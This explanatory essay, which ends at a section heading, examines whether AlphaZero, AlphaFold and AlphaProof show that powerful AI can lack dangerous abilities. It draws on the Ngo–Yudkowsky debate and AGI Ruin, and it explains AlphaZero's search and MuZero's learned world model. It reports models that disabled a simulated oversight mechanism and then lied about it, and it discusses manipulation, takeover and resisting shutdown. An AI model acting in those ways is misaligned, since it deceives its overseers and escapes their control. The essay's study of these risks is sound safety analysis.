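# AlphaFold, AlphaZero and whether powerful AI can lack dangerous abilities

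## The systems and the argument they are meant to answer

AlphaZero, AlphaFold and AlphaProof are artificial intelligence (AI) systems from DeepMind, a London company now called Google DeepMind. AlphaZero plays board games, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of protein molecules, and AlphaProof proves mathematical theorems. Each outperformed every earlier program at its task, and none of these tasks requires knowledge of human beings, so the systems are often cited in a dispute about the dangers of AI. Some researchers hold that a machine able to solve very hard problems will also, by the same means, be able to deceive people and take power from them. Others respond that a chess program plays extremely well and shows no ability to deceive anyone.

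The three systems are cited against the entanglement claim, the view that nobody can get the ability to solve hard, valuable problems without also getting dangerous abilities. Judging whether they refute it requires a little background on how such programs are developed.

### Networks, training and search

All three systems rely on neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple calculating units, arranged in layers, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights together determine what output the network gives for each input. A computer sets the weights during training by feeding the network examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The network can learn to detect features that no programmer specified. In image recognition, for example, the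 first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

When correct answers are available, training can compare the network's output with them. Reinforcement learning is for tasks that have no such answers but have a way to score results. The system tries actions and receives a numerical score for the result (a win or a loss, say), and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely.

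Search happens while a program is working on a particular problem. Before choosing a step, the program explores possible continuations several steps deep and estimates how good the resulting positions are. AlphaZero and AlphaProof both combine search with a network that proposes continuations worth trying.

A narrow system has inputs, outputs and training that all concern one limited domain. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from very broad data, mostly human text and computer code, and people use it for many kinds of task. Some systems are hard to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, a later version of AlphaFold, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this type to neighbouring tasks, such as predicting where a small molecule will bind to a protein. A more useful test for the entanglement claim is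 whether the training included anything about people or the wider world. AlphaFold 3's training did not, so it is still narrow by that test.

### The three systems

AlphaZero takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes training separate copies for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Each copy was given only the rules of its game and learned by playing against itself. The chess copy overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, after four hours of training. The finished version then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and losing none.

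AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms in space from the protein's chain of amino acids and the chains of related proteins. This problem had been open for more than 50 years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports how the system did in a blind test on structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångström for the next best method. *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold* notes that the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognised the work and that a free database now holds predicted structures for almost every known protein.

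AlphaProof takes a mathematical statement in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and outputs the steps of a proof or disproof. It became famous at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). It is the least narrow of the three systems because its network was first trained on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words or symbols) of code and mathematical text, as described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025).

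The three tasks all have closed domains. Their inputs and permitted outputs are fixed, and a result is easy to score using a rulebook, a large set of known answers or an automatic checker.

### What "superhuman" means

A system is superhuman when it outperforms the best people on a stated measure or, where people have no native skill at the task, the best earlier method. The measure matters because "superhuman" covers rather different situations.

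By 2017, comparing chess programs with human players was no longer informative, because Deep Blue had beaten the world champion in 1997 and programs had kept improving. Silver and colleagues therefore tested AlphaZero against another program. People don't work out protein structures by eye, so AlphaFold has to be compared with rival programs and with laboratory measurements, which were the reliable way to learn a structure before AlphaFold but took months or years. Jumper and colleagues made both comparisons and found AlphaFold's accuracy competitive with experiment in a majority of cases.

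AlphaProof was not superhuman in 2024, at least by the contest's standard. A gold medal required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Contestants worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems, after people had translated all the problems into Lean by hand. Still, it solved the year's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved.

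A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, and nobody expects it to scheme against its owner. It doesn't refute the entanglement claim, because that claim is about problems that no fixed procedure solves. A good counterexample therefore has to be a system that solves problems of that kind. A fair part of the disagreement over AlphaZero and AlphaFold is about whether they are more like a very large calculator or a very specialised scientist.

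### The worry

Suppose a company builds an AI that can do extremely hard and useful work, such as inventing a new technology. The system has to find a way past obstacles that nobody listed in advance, predict the result of each step, and change the plan when a step fails. In the real world, some obstacles are people. The skills that get the system past a technical obstacle might work just as well on a supervisor. It could estimate what the supervisor believes, tell a convincing lie, and stop anyone from shutting it down before it finishes the work. If that is right, developers cannot get the useful work without also creating a system that is able to take control, and everyone's safety depends on it never doing so.

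Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI for more than two decades, argued over whether powerful AI can lack dangerous abilities in a long written conversation in September 2021. Yudkowsky said that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. At best, one might get it to refuse to drive the blue cars. Ngo thought a theorem prover could go far beyond human level without having any goals about the real world. Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what proving theorems requires will think the abilities involved are more separate than they are.

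The comparison with cars illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it. Everyone already knows that a car's paint doesn't affect how it drives, but people disagree about whether the step from proving theorems to manipulating people is an equally superficial change.

### The dangerous abilities

Dangerous abilities are those that would let a system act against people on its own initiative. Published lists of these abilities differ in minor ways. The one below draws on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and on *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which sets out what developers should test their models for.

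- Modelling people is predicting what humans believe, want or will do; the usual technical name is theory of mind.
- Manipulation is getting people to believe or do things that they otherwise would not.
- Deception is causing false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the system's own aims, and it takes a good forecast of how a lie will go down as well as a record of what to hold back.
- Situational awareness is having and using information about oneself, such as being an AI model, which company did the training, and whether the present task is a test.
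- Gaining resources means obtaining money, computing power or access, for instance by earning income online, breaking into other computers, or running further copies of oneself on rented machines.
- Long-range planning in the real world is carrying through plans of many steps over long periods and repairing them when something unforeseen happens.

The last entry includes the words "in the real world" because AlphaZero looks many moves ahead, but only on a board.

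General-purpose models have already shown some of these abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory experiments in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes "control-undermining capabilities" from propensities, which are how often and why systems use those capabilities. The entanglement claim concerns only capabilities, so someone could accept it completely and still expect good training to produce a system that never uses dangerous abilities against people. AlphaZero is attractive as a model for safe AI because no one has to trust its inclinations, which hardly matter if it has no means of acting on them.

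### Harmful knowledge in human hands

A system can also be dangerous because of what a person does with it. Shevlane and colleagues' list of risky capabilities has an entry for weapons, which covers a model that gives workable instructions for a biological weapon or helps with discoveries that make new weapons possible. Such a model need not deceive anybody or plan anything, because the user supplies the intention and does the scheming. This kind of harmful knowledge is not a dangerous ability in the sense above.

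A narrow system may thus lack everything on the list and still contain knowledge that could be used to kill people. A program that predicts how proteins behave does not need a theory of mind, but its predictions could in principle help someone design a toxin as well as a drug. A few skills, including hacking, are relevant both to misuse by people and to a system acting alone, since a criminal can direct a system to hack and a system acting alone would probably need to hack.

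In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) regards the power that AI confers as the fundamental problem, whether humans or a rogue system wield it. "Deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use," Nielsen writes, citing quantum mechanics, which led to much of modern medicine and electronics but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. This may well be right, but it is separate from the entanglement claim, and completely refuting that claim would not refute it. Even if the only advanced AIs were inert scientific tools, some doomsday cults would still want to use them.

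### Two questions

The dispute affects what people should build. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for preventing the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) and building something else instead. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) suggests that a collection of narrow tools may lower the risk of losing control, because operating autonomously in the world requires a wide range of skills. Such plans are much more useful if narrow systems can do the work people want from general ones.

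Later in September 2021, Ngo set out the case for optimism in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He wrote that chess, once considered the pinnacle of human reasoning, had been solved by an algorithm "essentially useless for real-world tasks". Other systems that were far from general had since succeeded at Go, some video games and protein folding. Ngo expected the pattern to hold until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research. In a comment on the document, Yudkowsky granted part of this. He was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, then an unsolved problem about prime numbers, before any catastrophe. He was less comfortable with the idea of an AI designing nanomachinery to be made in protein-built factories, and called the two "legitimately different orders of problem".

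According to a reply in the discussion of *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe*, an AI that can do science is much harder to keep inside a sealed domain than a chess program. A chess program optimises only inside its game, but science is usually a real-world task.

The first question is whether AlphaZero, AlphaFold and AlphaProof show that developers can build a system that solves hard problems without the dangerous abilities. The second is whether, if so, the same is true of open-ended technology design, which means finding and carrying out a way to achieve a new physical capability when nobody knows the steps, or even all the relevant facts, in advance. One can consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second, and Yudkowsky's comment comes close to doing so.

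## What exactly is claimed to be inseparable

People state the entanglement claim loosely. It can cover every hard problem or only a few, and every machine anyone could build or only those today's methods produce. A critic who brings up AlphaZero may be attacking one version of the claim while the other side defends another. At least five versions are worth telling apart.

- Universal: every system that is superhuman at a hard intellectual task has dangerous abilities.
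- Task-relative: there are some tasks, such as inventing a major new technology, that no system can do without dangerous abilities.
- Method-relative: present methods of training a system to do very hard, valuable work will also give it dangerous abilities.
- Nearness: a system that does very hard, valuable work may lack dangerous abilities, but a small change would supply them.
- Practical: developers can build a system that does valuable work without dangerous abilities, but it will lose to one that has them.

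AlphaZero refutes the universal version and leaves the other four standing.

### What AlphaZero refutes

AlphaZero plays chess better than any human and cannot deceive or manipulate anybody, so the universal version of the claim is false. Hardly anyone holds it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* includes a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his writing on the risks of AI, says that many machines "already perform at superhuman levels in narrow domains" and gives calculators and chess programs as examples. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Yudkowsky and many others think even a chess program would become dangerous with enough optimisation. Someone who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that they had "never heard anyone express this belief". In a September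 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo said that existing systems beat people at quite a few tasks without search abilities general enough even to attempt a takeover. Yudkowsky agreed, replying "Indubitably and indeed, this is so."

Denying that chess is a hard intellectual task, on the grounds that a machine can do it, would make the universal version true only by definition, because "hard" would then just mean "needs dangerous abilities".

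The MIRI employee and the post's author disagreed about why chess programs are safe. The employee thought it was because they have so few possible outputs, so someone could list every move in advance and check that none of them kills anybody. The author replied that narrow training matters more, because a language model can also learn chess. That seems right, because a chatbot restricted to outputting chess moves still contains whatever it learned about people, and its owner can lift the restriction at any time.

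### Evidence for the other four versions

The task-relative version is about some tasks, so a narrow system can refute it only for the task it does. AlphaFold shows that predicting protein structures needs no dangerous abilities, but a defender can name a harder task. This would be moving the goalposts if nobody had named the harder task in advance, but Yudkowsky had already named designing nanomachines. He told Ngo that if this posed no challenges "different in kind from protein folding", people could perhaps do it safely with AlphaFold 3, which did not exist at the time. He did not think they could, so a narrow system that designed working nanomachines would be strong evidence against him.

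One way to support the task-relative version is to break a task into steps and show that one of them is itself a dangerous ability. This is easy for some tasks. For example, when Ngo suggested that AI might supply arguments compelling enough to make world leaders slow down AI development, Yudkowsky replied that this amounts to superhuman manipulation. The argument for nanomachines is longer and depends on what research involves.

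The method-relative version describes a tendency. AlphaZero is evidence against it, because present methods produced AlphaZero, but a tendency can have exceptions. Better evidence would come from training many systems for useful skills, on different kinds of data, and testing each for abilities it wasn't trained to have. The method-relative version would have strong support if unwanted abilities became more common as the wanted skill improved, even in systems whose training data had nothing to do with those abilities.

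In 2021 the closest thing to such evidence was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which Yudkowsky and Ngo read differently. Yudkowsky recalled that the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for each of many domains. GPT-3 picked up many skills from one simple design, which Yudkowsky took as a hint that abilities are more correlated than people expect. Ngo accepted it as evidence against Hanson, but added that GPT-3 could do a range of reasoning tasks "while still not being very agentic", meaning that it hardly pursued goals of its own. Both readings are reasonable, because GPT-3 acquired a surprising number of the skills people use in text together, but not the ability to carry out a long plan.

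Observing what a system does isn't enough to assess the nearness version. Ngo described a planner that receives an imaginary situation and a goal and writes out a plan. Yudkowsky replied that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous than a system acting in the world, but that anyone could give it the real world as its situation, and it would then be dangerous without any internal change. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the conversation, noted that writing a plan differs from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" (one typed instruction) from being the frightening kind of system.

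To test how close a system is to being dangerous, researchers can try to add the missing abilities and measure how much data, computing and labour this takes. AlphaZero would probably turn out to be far from dangerous. To make it manipulate people, a developer would have to add language and all the necessary knowledge of human beings, which would amount to building a different system and attaching it to a chess program. Ngo's planner is much closer to danger if its world model covers the real world, including people. The distance depends on what a system already represents, so we can't use AlphaZero to judge a system that must represent laboratories, suppliers and staff.

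Anyone who makes the practical version of the claim already accepts that a safe system is possible, so no single system could refute it. To test it, we would need to know whether narrow systems keep up with general-purpose models at the same work, and whether buyers and governments would accept a weaker product in exchange for safety.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky used the car comparison again in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on MIRI's website that lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Point 8 begins with the method-relative claim that the best algorithms for problems we want solved, which are also the easiest for optimisation to find, "readily generalize to problems we'd rather the AI not solve". He then writes that "you can't build a system" that drives only red cars, because "all red-car-driving algorithms" work for blue ones. Taken literally, this second claim is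 stronger because it covers every possible algorithm.

Yudkowsky does not mean the slogan literally. In the introduction to the essay, he says that nothing on the list is about impossibility in principle. A year earlier, he had told Ngo that one could in principle build a system that drives red cars but is hopeless with blue ones, but that the first one that training produces is liable to drive both. In his notes on that conversation, Soares writes that Yudkowsky thinks people could build an AI with almost any given safety property, but that many of these properties don't appear by default and take a worrying amount of time to master.

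Driving a red car and driving a blue car take the same skill because the two tasks share practically everything that matters. The roads and the controls are the same, and so is the right response to a child running into the street. Someone who can drive a red car needs no new facts or practice to drive a blue one. To get a network that drives red cars well but fails on blue ones, a developer would have to train it to notice the colour and then drive badly, so separating the two abilities would take additional work.

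In a less extreme example, Yudkowsky told Ngo he would have liked to predict that a language model could learn to multiply 27 by 18 without learning to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres, but Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, had shown that the two abilities were very close. Finding the area takes one additional fact, that area is length times width, which the model had learned from its training text.

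Chess and manipulation are very far apart by this standard. Playing chess well requires knowledge of how pieces move and which positions tend to win, while a manipulator needs to know what a particular person believes and wants, and how that person is likely to take a given remark. No amount of computing power can derive such knowledge about a person from the rules of chess.

The two tasks share an outline, in that a good chess player and a good liar both consider options, predict what will follow from each, judge the results against a goal and choose the best option. This is means-end search, which the alignment literature calls consequentialist reasoning. Yudkowsky tried to describe it to Ngo as a search for inputs that get a high score after passing through "a result function and then a result-scoring function". But skill at one task need not carry over to another with the same outline.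 The copy of AlphaZero trained on chess cannot play shogi, a fairly close relative. If the ability to search were enough to transfer skill between tasks, one copy could have played both games.

So the comparison with cars fails for chess, but Yudkowsky doesn't rely on it there. Commenting on Ngo's summary of their first discussion, he wrote that there is a deep connection by default even between chipping flint handaxes and taking over the world, provided that the learner acquires the skill "in a very general way". Under that condition the comparison is much more plausible. A mind that already understands physics, companies and people needs few new facts to switch from designing a machine to deceiving an engineer, much as a driver needs few to switch from a red car to a blue one. But Ngo and others doubt that a system has to learn in a very general way before it can do the valuable work.

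Yudkowsky added that a system that has only ever driven red cars can still be able to drive a blue one. Someone who only watched it drive would see no sign of that ability.

### Abilities that evolution joined

Ngo argued that the same human brain can do chess, physics and office politics because of how humans evolved. This was a reply to the natural inference that these abilities come as a package. Our ancestors had to keep a body alive in harsh surroundings, and they lived in groups that rewarded the pursuit of power. They also faced what Ngo called the genomic bottleneck. Genes cannot pass on most of what parents have learned, so every child has to learn it again, which favours brains that can learn many kinds of things. A neural network that learns from scientific problems was not shaped by these conditions.

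Ngo concluded that human brains are badly optimised for research and well optimised for seeking power. An AI as good at science as Einstein should then be significantly easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

Yudkowsky accepted much of this, including the genomic bottleneck, and even agreed "in a certain broad sense" that science should be the easier of the two. But he replied, as he had about theorem proving, that Ngo would overestimate how separable the two are until Ngo knew what they have in common. Ngo answered that ignorance can also cause the opposite mistake, since people who don't know the mechanisms behind different abilities tend to lump them together. "Yup," Yudkowsky replied. Someone who didn't know that the brain has separate areas for vision and hearing would be more inclined to assume that any mind that sees must also hear.

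An appeal to ignorance therefore doesn't favour either side. To find out which mistake is larger, someone has to say what the shared element is, and Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't had much luck explaining it. The shared element can't be means-end search alone, because AlphaZero has that and lacks the dangerous abilities.

Yudkowsky also argues from human evolution. Ngo had proposed asking how much additional reward an AI that designs nanomachines would get from starting to model humans, compared with becoming better at engineering. If the answer is "very little", training would hardly push the AI towards modelling people. Yudkowsky replied that human abilities hadn't come about that way. Evolution selected for toolmaking and scheming against rivals, and in his account the scheming required people to model one another, which let them model themselves and so think more generally. People built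 nuclear power plants much later, using abilities that had evolved for other purposes.

This does show that selection for a few skills can produce others that nothing rewarded, and Ngo's measure would miss that. But the example is awkward for Yudkowsky because evolution rewarded scheming and produced the ability to do physics as a by-product, whereas the fear about AI is that developers will reward physics and get scheming. If a single general ability lies behind both, the transfer may well work in either direction, but one species is not enough to show it. Humans also evolved among rivals from the start, while AlphaFold's training contained none.

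In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo tried another argument. He expected AI to become better at research than a person of well below average ability before anyone builds a generally intelligent machine. Such a person has much the same kind of brain as Einstein, so Ngo thought it would be a strange coincidence if the upper limit for narrow systems lay in the small gap between their abilities. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected the limit lay below both. He found it hard to picture something "as generally intelligent as a chimp" that could make progress in new areas of science because it was specialised for research. Ngo called this a strong prediction, and it is one of the more testable claims in the exchange. But testing it requires a scientific system with narrow training, because the success of general-purpose models in research can't settle the question.

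### Safe but useless

Ngo also suggested limiting a capable system through its training. A system trained only on experiments lasting a few hours or days might reason very well over that period but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because it never needed long-term memory. Yudkowsky countered that limits set in training don't always hold afterwards. He recalled that a language model called Transformer-XL was trained with a window of about 380 tokens and then turned out to work with about 4,000.

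He then asked what anyone would do with an intelligence weakened in this way. If a rock were enough to save the world, he wrote, "I can build you a very safe rock."

Points 5 to 7 of *AGI Ruin* explain this reply. In point 5 Yudkowsky writes that building a weak, safe system is not enough, because somebody else will build a stronger one later. His example is a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff.

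Point 6 introduces the pivotal use, a use of AI that would stop anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. In the conversation with Ngo, he imagined self-replicating nanomachines doing this. He chose the example as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal use would require, not as a recommendation.

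In point 7, Yudkowsky denies that there are any weak pivotal uses. He argues that people cannot solve the problem by themselves today, partly because their opponents are about as capable as they are. They would have to rely on a system that can work out things they could not, and he holds that nothing able to do the job is "passively safe in virtue of its weakness".

Anyone who gives this reply concedes that an AI can be usefully skilled at weak tasks without having dangerous abilities, and that these tasks include some that no human can do well. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if a machine-checked proof of some theorem could save the world, he would turn to building theorem provers at once. Soares wrote that AlphaZero and GPT are not destroying the world partly because they work by memorising very large numbers of shallow patterns, and that he expected systems of this type neither to save people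 nor to kill them. Another example of a harmless superhuman system therefore changes little, because the dispute is now about which tasks matter.

Even for nanomachines, Yudkowsky's answer to Ngo was qualified. He asked whether an AI could be good only at designing them, without also being superhuman at manipulating people, and answered, "Perhaps, but not by default." He counted a nanomachine designer that never learns enough to grasp "the big picture containing humans" among the more plausible miracles that could be named in advance. So on the task he cares about most, he defends the method-relative version of the claim, not the task-relative one.

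In point 7, Yudkowsky argues that because people can't do the job, any system that can do it isn't weak enough to be safe. This doesn't follow, since AlphaFold did something that people couldn't do and is about as safe as a program can be. The argument needs a further premise about the kind of task involved. Yudkowsky gives one in point 11, where he argues that a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive, so a system that succeeds must generalise far beyond its training. That may be true, but it is a claim about technology design, and calling a task pivotal doesn't establish it.

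### Who needs a pivotal use?

These points also use an unusual standard of usefulness. A narrow system that cured most cancers would fail it, because curing cancer doesn't prevent anybody from building a dangerous AI. Someone who mainly wants the medicines may be happy with systems that Yudkowsky would class with the sponge. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues that "Tool AI", meaning AI that stays a tool for people, can provide almost everything humanity wants. If governments also stopped companies from building general intelligence, as he proposes, point 5's premise that somebody will soon build the stronger system would no longer hold. Yudkowsky thinks that premise is secure, but it is a judgement about politics, not about how abilities fit together in a mind.

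Ngo suggested a political alternative, in which AI might help monitor every project working towards general intelligence closely enough for the United States and China to cooperate without each fearing that the other was racing in secret. Yudkowsky replied that countries don't behave like that, and that politically feasible monitoring wouldn't keep the world safe once the know-how had spread. He also asked why, if such monitoring was possible, people shouldn't do it now, since the AI would be doing little of the work.

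*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022) records the views of eight team members on each point of Yudkowsky's list. Point 8, which contains the car example, was among the points that drew the most agreement. The respondents worked for the company that had built AlphaZero and AlphaFold, and presumably didn't think either system refuted it. However, some of them rated only a summary, which left out the cars and the claim about what nobody can build. They were mostly agreeing with the method-relative half of the point.

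Point 6 drew some of the most disagreement. The team accepted that the period of acute risk has to end somehow, but rejected the assumption that a small group will end it alone with a single dramatic act. One respondent thought that a strategy people can understand, carried out at a human pace, would probably be enough. Another listed better uses for advanced AI, including explaining the risks of misalignment and devising better regulation. This respondent also expected most of the world to support building many limited systems instead of one enormously ambitious one.

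The team was split on points 5 and 7. One respondent agreed that a weak system would not end the period of risk. Another objected that narrow AI could help humans cooperate. Two more disagreed with point 5 "on principle". They wanted researchers to work out how to reduce the risk using fairly narrow systems, and regarded this as an unsolved problem rather than something one can "just do". One respondent objected to point 7, suggesting that some engineering solutions may not need a highly capable general agent.

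The survey's sample was small, with eight people from one company who spoke only for themselves. They also said they often agreed with a statement while doubting that it made catastrophe much more likely, and they couldn't record both views in a single rating. The survey still shows that someone can accept most of point 8 and reject the standard by which harmless systems count as useless.

The team also listed the questions behind its disagreements, including whether AI will become useful for alignment research and cooperation before or after it becomes capable of advanced deception. Ngo had bet on "before". Yudkowsky had told him that much of his own concern was "about what happens first", not about what can be done in principle. Even if two abilities are impossible to separate in the long run, they could arrive several years apart, which might give people enough time to use the first without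 facing the second.

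## What game-playing systems can do and what they lack

AlphaZero is superhuman at board games and harmless. Whether other powerful systems could be harmless in the same way depends on why AlphaZero is. The reason might be something developers could copy in a system for chemistry or engineering, or it might be specific to board games.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network assigns probabilities to moves, which the search uses as a first guess about where to look. The network also estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, as a single number called the value.

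Monte Carlo tree search then tests the first guess by building a tree, with the current position at its root and possible moves and replies as its branches. The tree grows through simulations (800 for each move during training), and each simulation has three steps.

1. Starting from the root, the search follows branches down the tree, using a formula to pick one move at each position, until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree.
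2. It adds that position and runs the network on it once, which gives move probabilities and a value.
3. It carries the value back up the path and updates two records for every move along the way: how many simulations have used the move, and how good the results were on average. A good result for one player counts as a bad one for the other.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, print the formula with the constants that AlphaZero used. At each position the search picks the move *a* with the highest total of

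$$Q(a) + C \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here *Q(a)* is the move's average result so far, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. *P(a)* is the network's probability for the move, *N(a)* is the number of simulations that have tried it, and *N* is the total for all moves from this position. *C* starts at 1.25 and rises slowly, to about 1.29 after 800 simulations. The first term favours moves that have worked well. The second gives a bonus to moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried.

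Suppose, for example, that a position has only three legal moves and the search has finished nine simulations.

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average result | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture a pawn | 0.6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Move a rook | 0.3 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Sacrifice the queen | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The rook move has the highest total, so the tenth simulation explores it, even though the network initially gave the capture a higher probability. The queen sacrifice has a much lower total because an untried move starts with an average of zero. But its bonus grows with every simulation that explores another move. If the other averages stay the same, the search first tries the sacrifice after about 32 simulations.

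If the network gives the position after the sacrifice a value of 0.9, and deeper simulations confirm it, the sacrifice gets nearly all the remaining visits. After 800 simulations it has about 717, compared with 53 for the capture and 30 for the rook move. In a match AlphaZero plays the most visited move, so it plays the queen sacrifice, which the network had rated the least likely move before the search.

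### How it learns

The network starts with random weights and learns from games in which AlphaZero plays both sides, using the search for every move. When a game ends, the rules give a result *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the result with the network's value estimate *v*, both on a scale from −1 to +1. If the estimate was 0.2 and the player won, the term is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. The second term compares the network's move probabilities *p* with *π*, each move's share of the visits in the search. In the example above, the network gave the sacrifice a probability of 10 per cent and the search gave it about 90 per cent of the visits, so this term is about 2.1. It would fall to about 0.4 if *p* matched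 *π*. The last term penalises large weights.

Training teaches AlphaZero's network to suggest immediately the moves that its search took 800 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better guesses and finds still better moves, which become the next training targets.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full account of AlphaZero, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in December 2018. Google used 5,000 of its specialised chips to generate games and 16 newer ones to train the networks. Training took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The copy trained on chess played 44 million games against itself, according to the 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues.

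The 2018 paper also reports a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, up from 100 games the year before. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. It also won 91.2 per cent of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion. Stockfish and its rivals have improved since, but these results still show how much a program can achieve when given only the rules of a game.

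### A world model of a board

AlphaZero's programmers gave it a perfect simulator of the rules, so it doesn't have to learn what happens when a knight moves. Its search uses the simulator to work out each new position. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced, has no simulator in its search and must learn how actions change the game.

MuZero has three functions. The first converts what the system observes, such as a board or recent frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the next hidden state and any points scored. The third turns a hidden state into move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search is much the same as AlphaZero's, except that the tree consists of hidden states. Only the real position at the root comes with a list of legal moves. Deeper in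 the tree, nothing in the program forbids illegal moves or stops the search from continuing after checkmate, but the network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur.

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. On Atari, it beat the best earlier system in 42 of the 57 games. In Go, it benefited from ten seconds of search per move, although its searches in training had lasted about a tenth of a second. On Atari, additional search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

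MuZero has a world model in the technical sense, since it predicts how its environment will change, but the environment is a board or a screen. Its hidden state only has to produce the right predictions of points, moves and values. It doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the board or screen. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, the system is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

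A system can learn a model of its surroundings, and plan with it, without learning anything about the real world. The model's contents depend on what helps to predict the score. A copy of MuZero trained on *Ms. Pac-Man* benefits from predicting the ghosts but gains nothing from predicting the console's owner. This is less reassuring for a system that learns from a laboratory, because the technicians' behaviour affects the results and the system could benefit from predicting it.

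### Why AlphaZero does nothing about being switched off

According to a well-known argument, an advanced AI with almost any goal will try to gather resources and stay in operation, because both are useful for nearly everything. AlphaZero fits this argument rather well if we look only at the board. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes its plans as having "instrumental goals along the way", such as capturing a piece or controlling more of the board. AlphaZero collects material and guards its king because doing so tends to lead to wins, and it gives up a piece when that is more likely to win.

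AlphaZero would finish more games if nobody ever unplugged it, but it does nothing to prevent people from unplugging it, because its moves, predictions and score concern only the game it is playing.

The output of AlphaZero's chess network covers 4,672 possible moves. Each move specifies only a piece's starting square and how it moves, so none of them can send a message or copy a file.

The input is 119 grids, each eight squares by eight. They record the last eight positions, whose turn it is, who may still castle, and the counts needed to apply the draw rules. Silver and colleagues list everything else the system receives: the layout of the board, the rules, the typical number of legal moves and a maximum game length. The simulator takes a position and a move and returns the next position. None of its positions represents the computer being off, so the search can never reach that state and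 compare it with the alternatives.

A game's score comes from applying the rules to the final position. If someone cuts the power halfway through, there is no final position to score, so the system learns nothing from that game. However often this happened, training would not push the weights towards preventing the next power cut.

Some of these limits are more secure than others. A developer can easily connect a system's outputs to something new. Limits on what a system can predict are a stronger safeguard, because a search can't select actions for results that the system can't represent. But training can still reward effects that a system doesn't represent. If a strange opening move crashed the opponent's program and the score counted a crash as a win, training would make that move more common, even though nothing in the system represented a computer. AlphaZero avoids this because the rules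 of the game alone decide who has won. A developer who wants the same safety elsewhere needs a score that nothing outside the domain can affect, which is hard to arrange if the score comes from a customer or a bank balance.

### What researchers found inside chess networks

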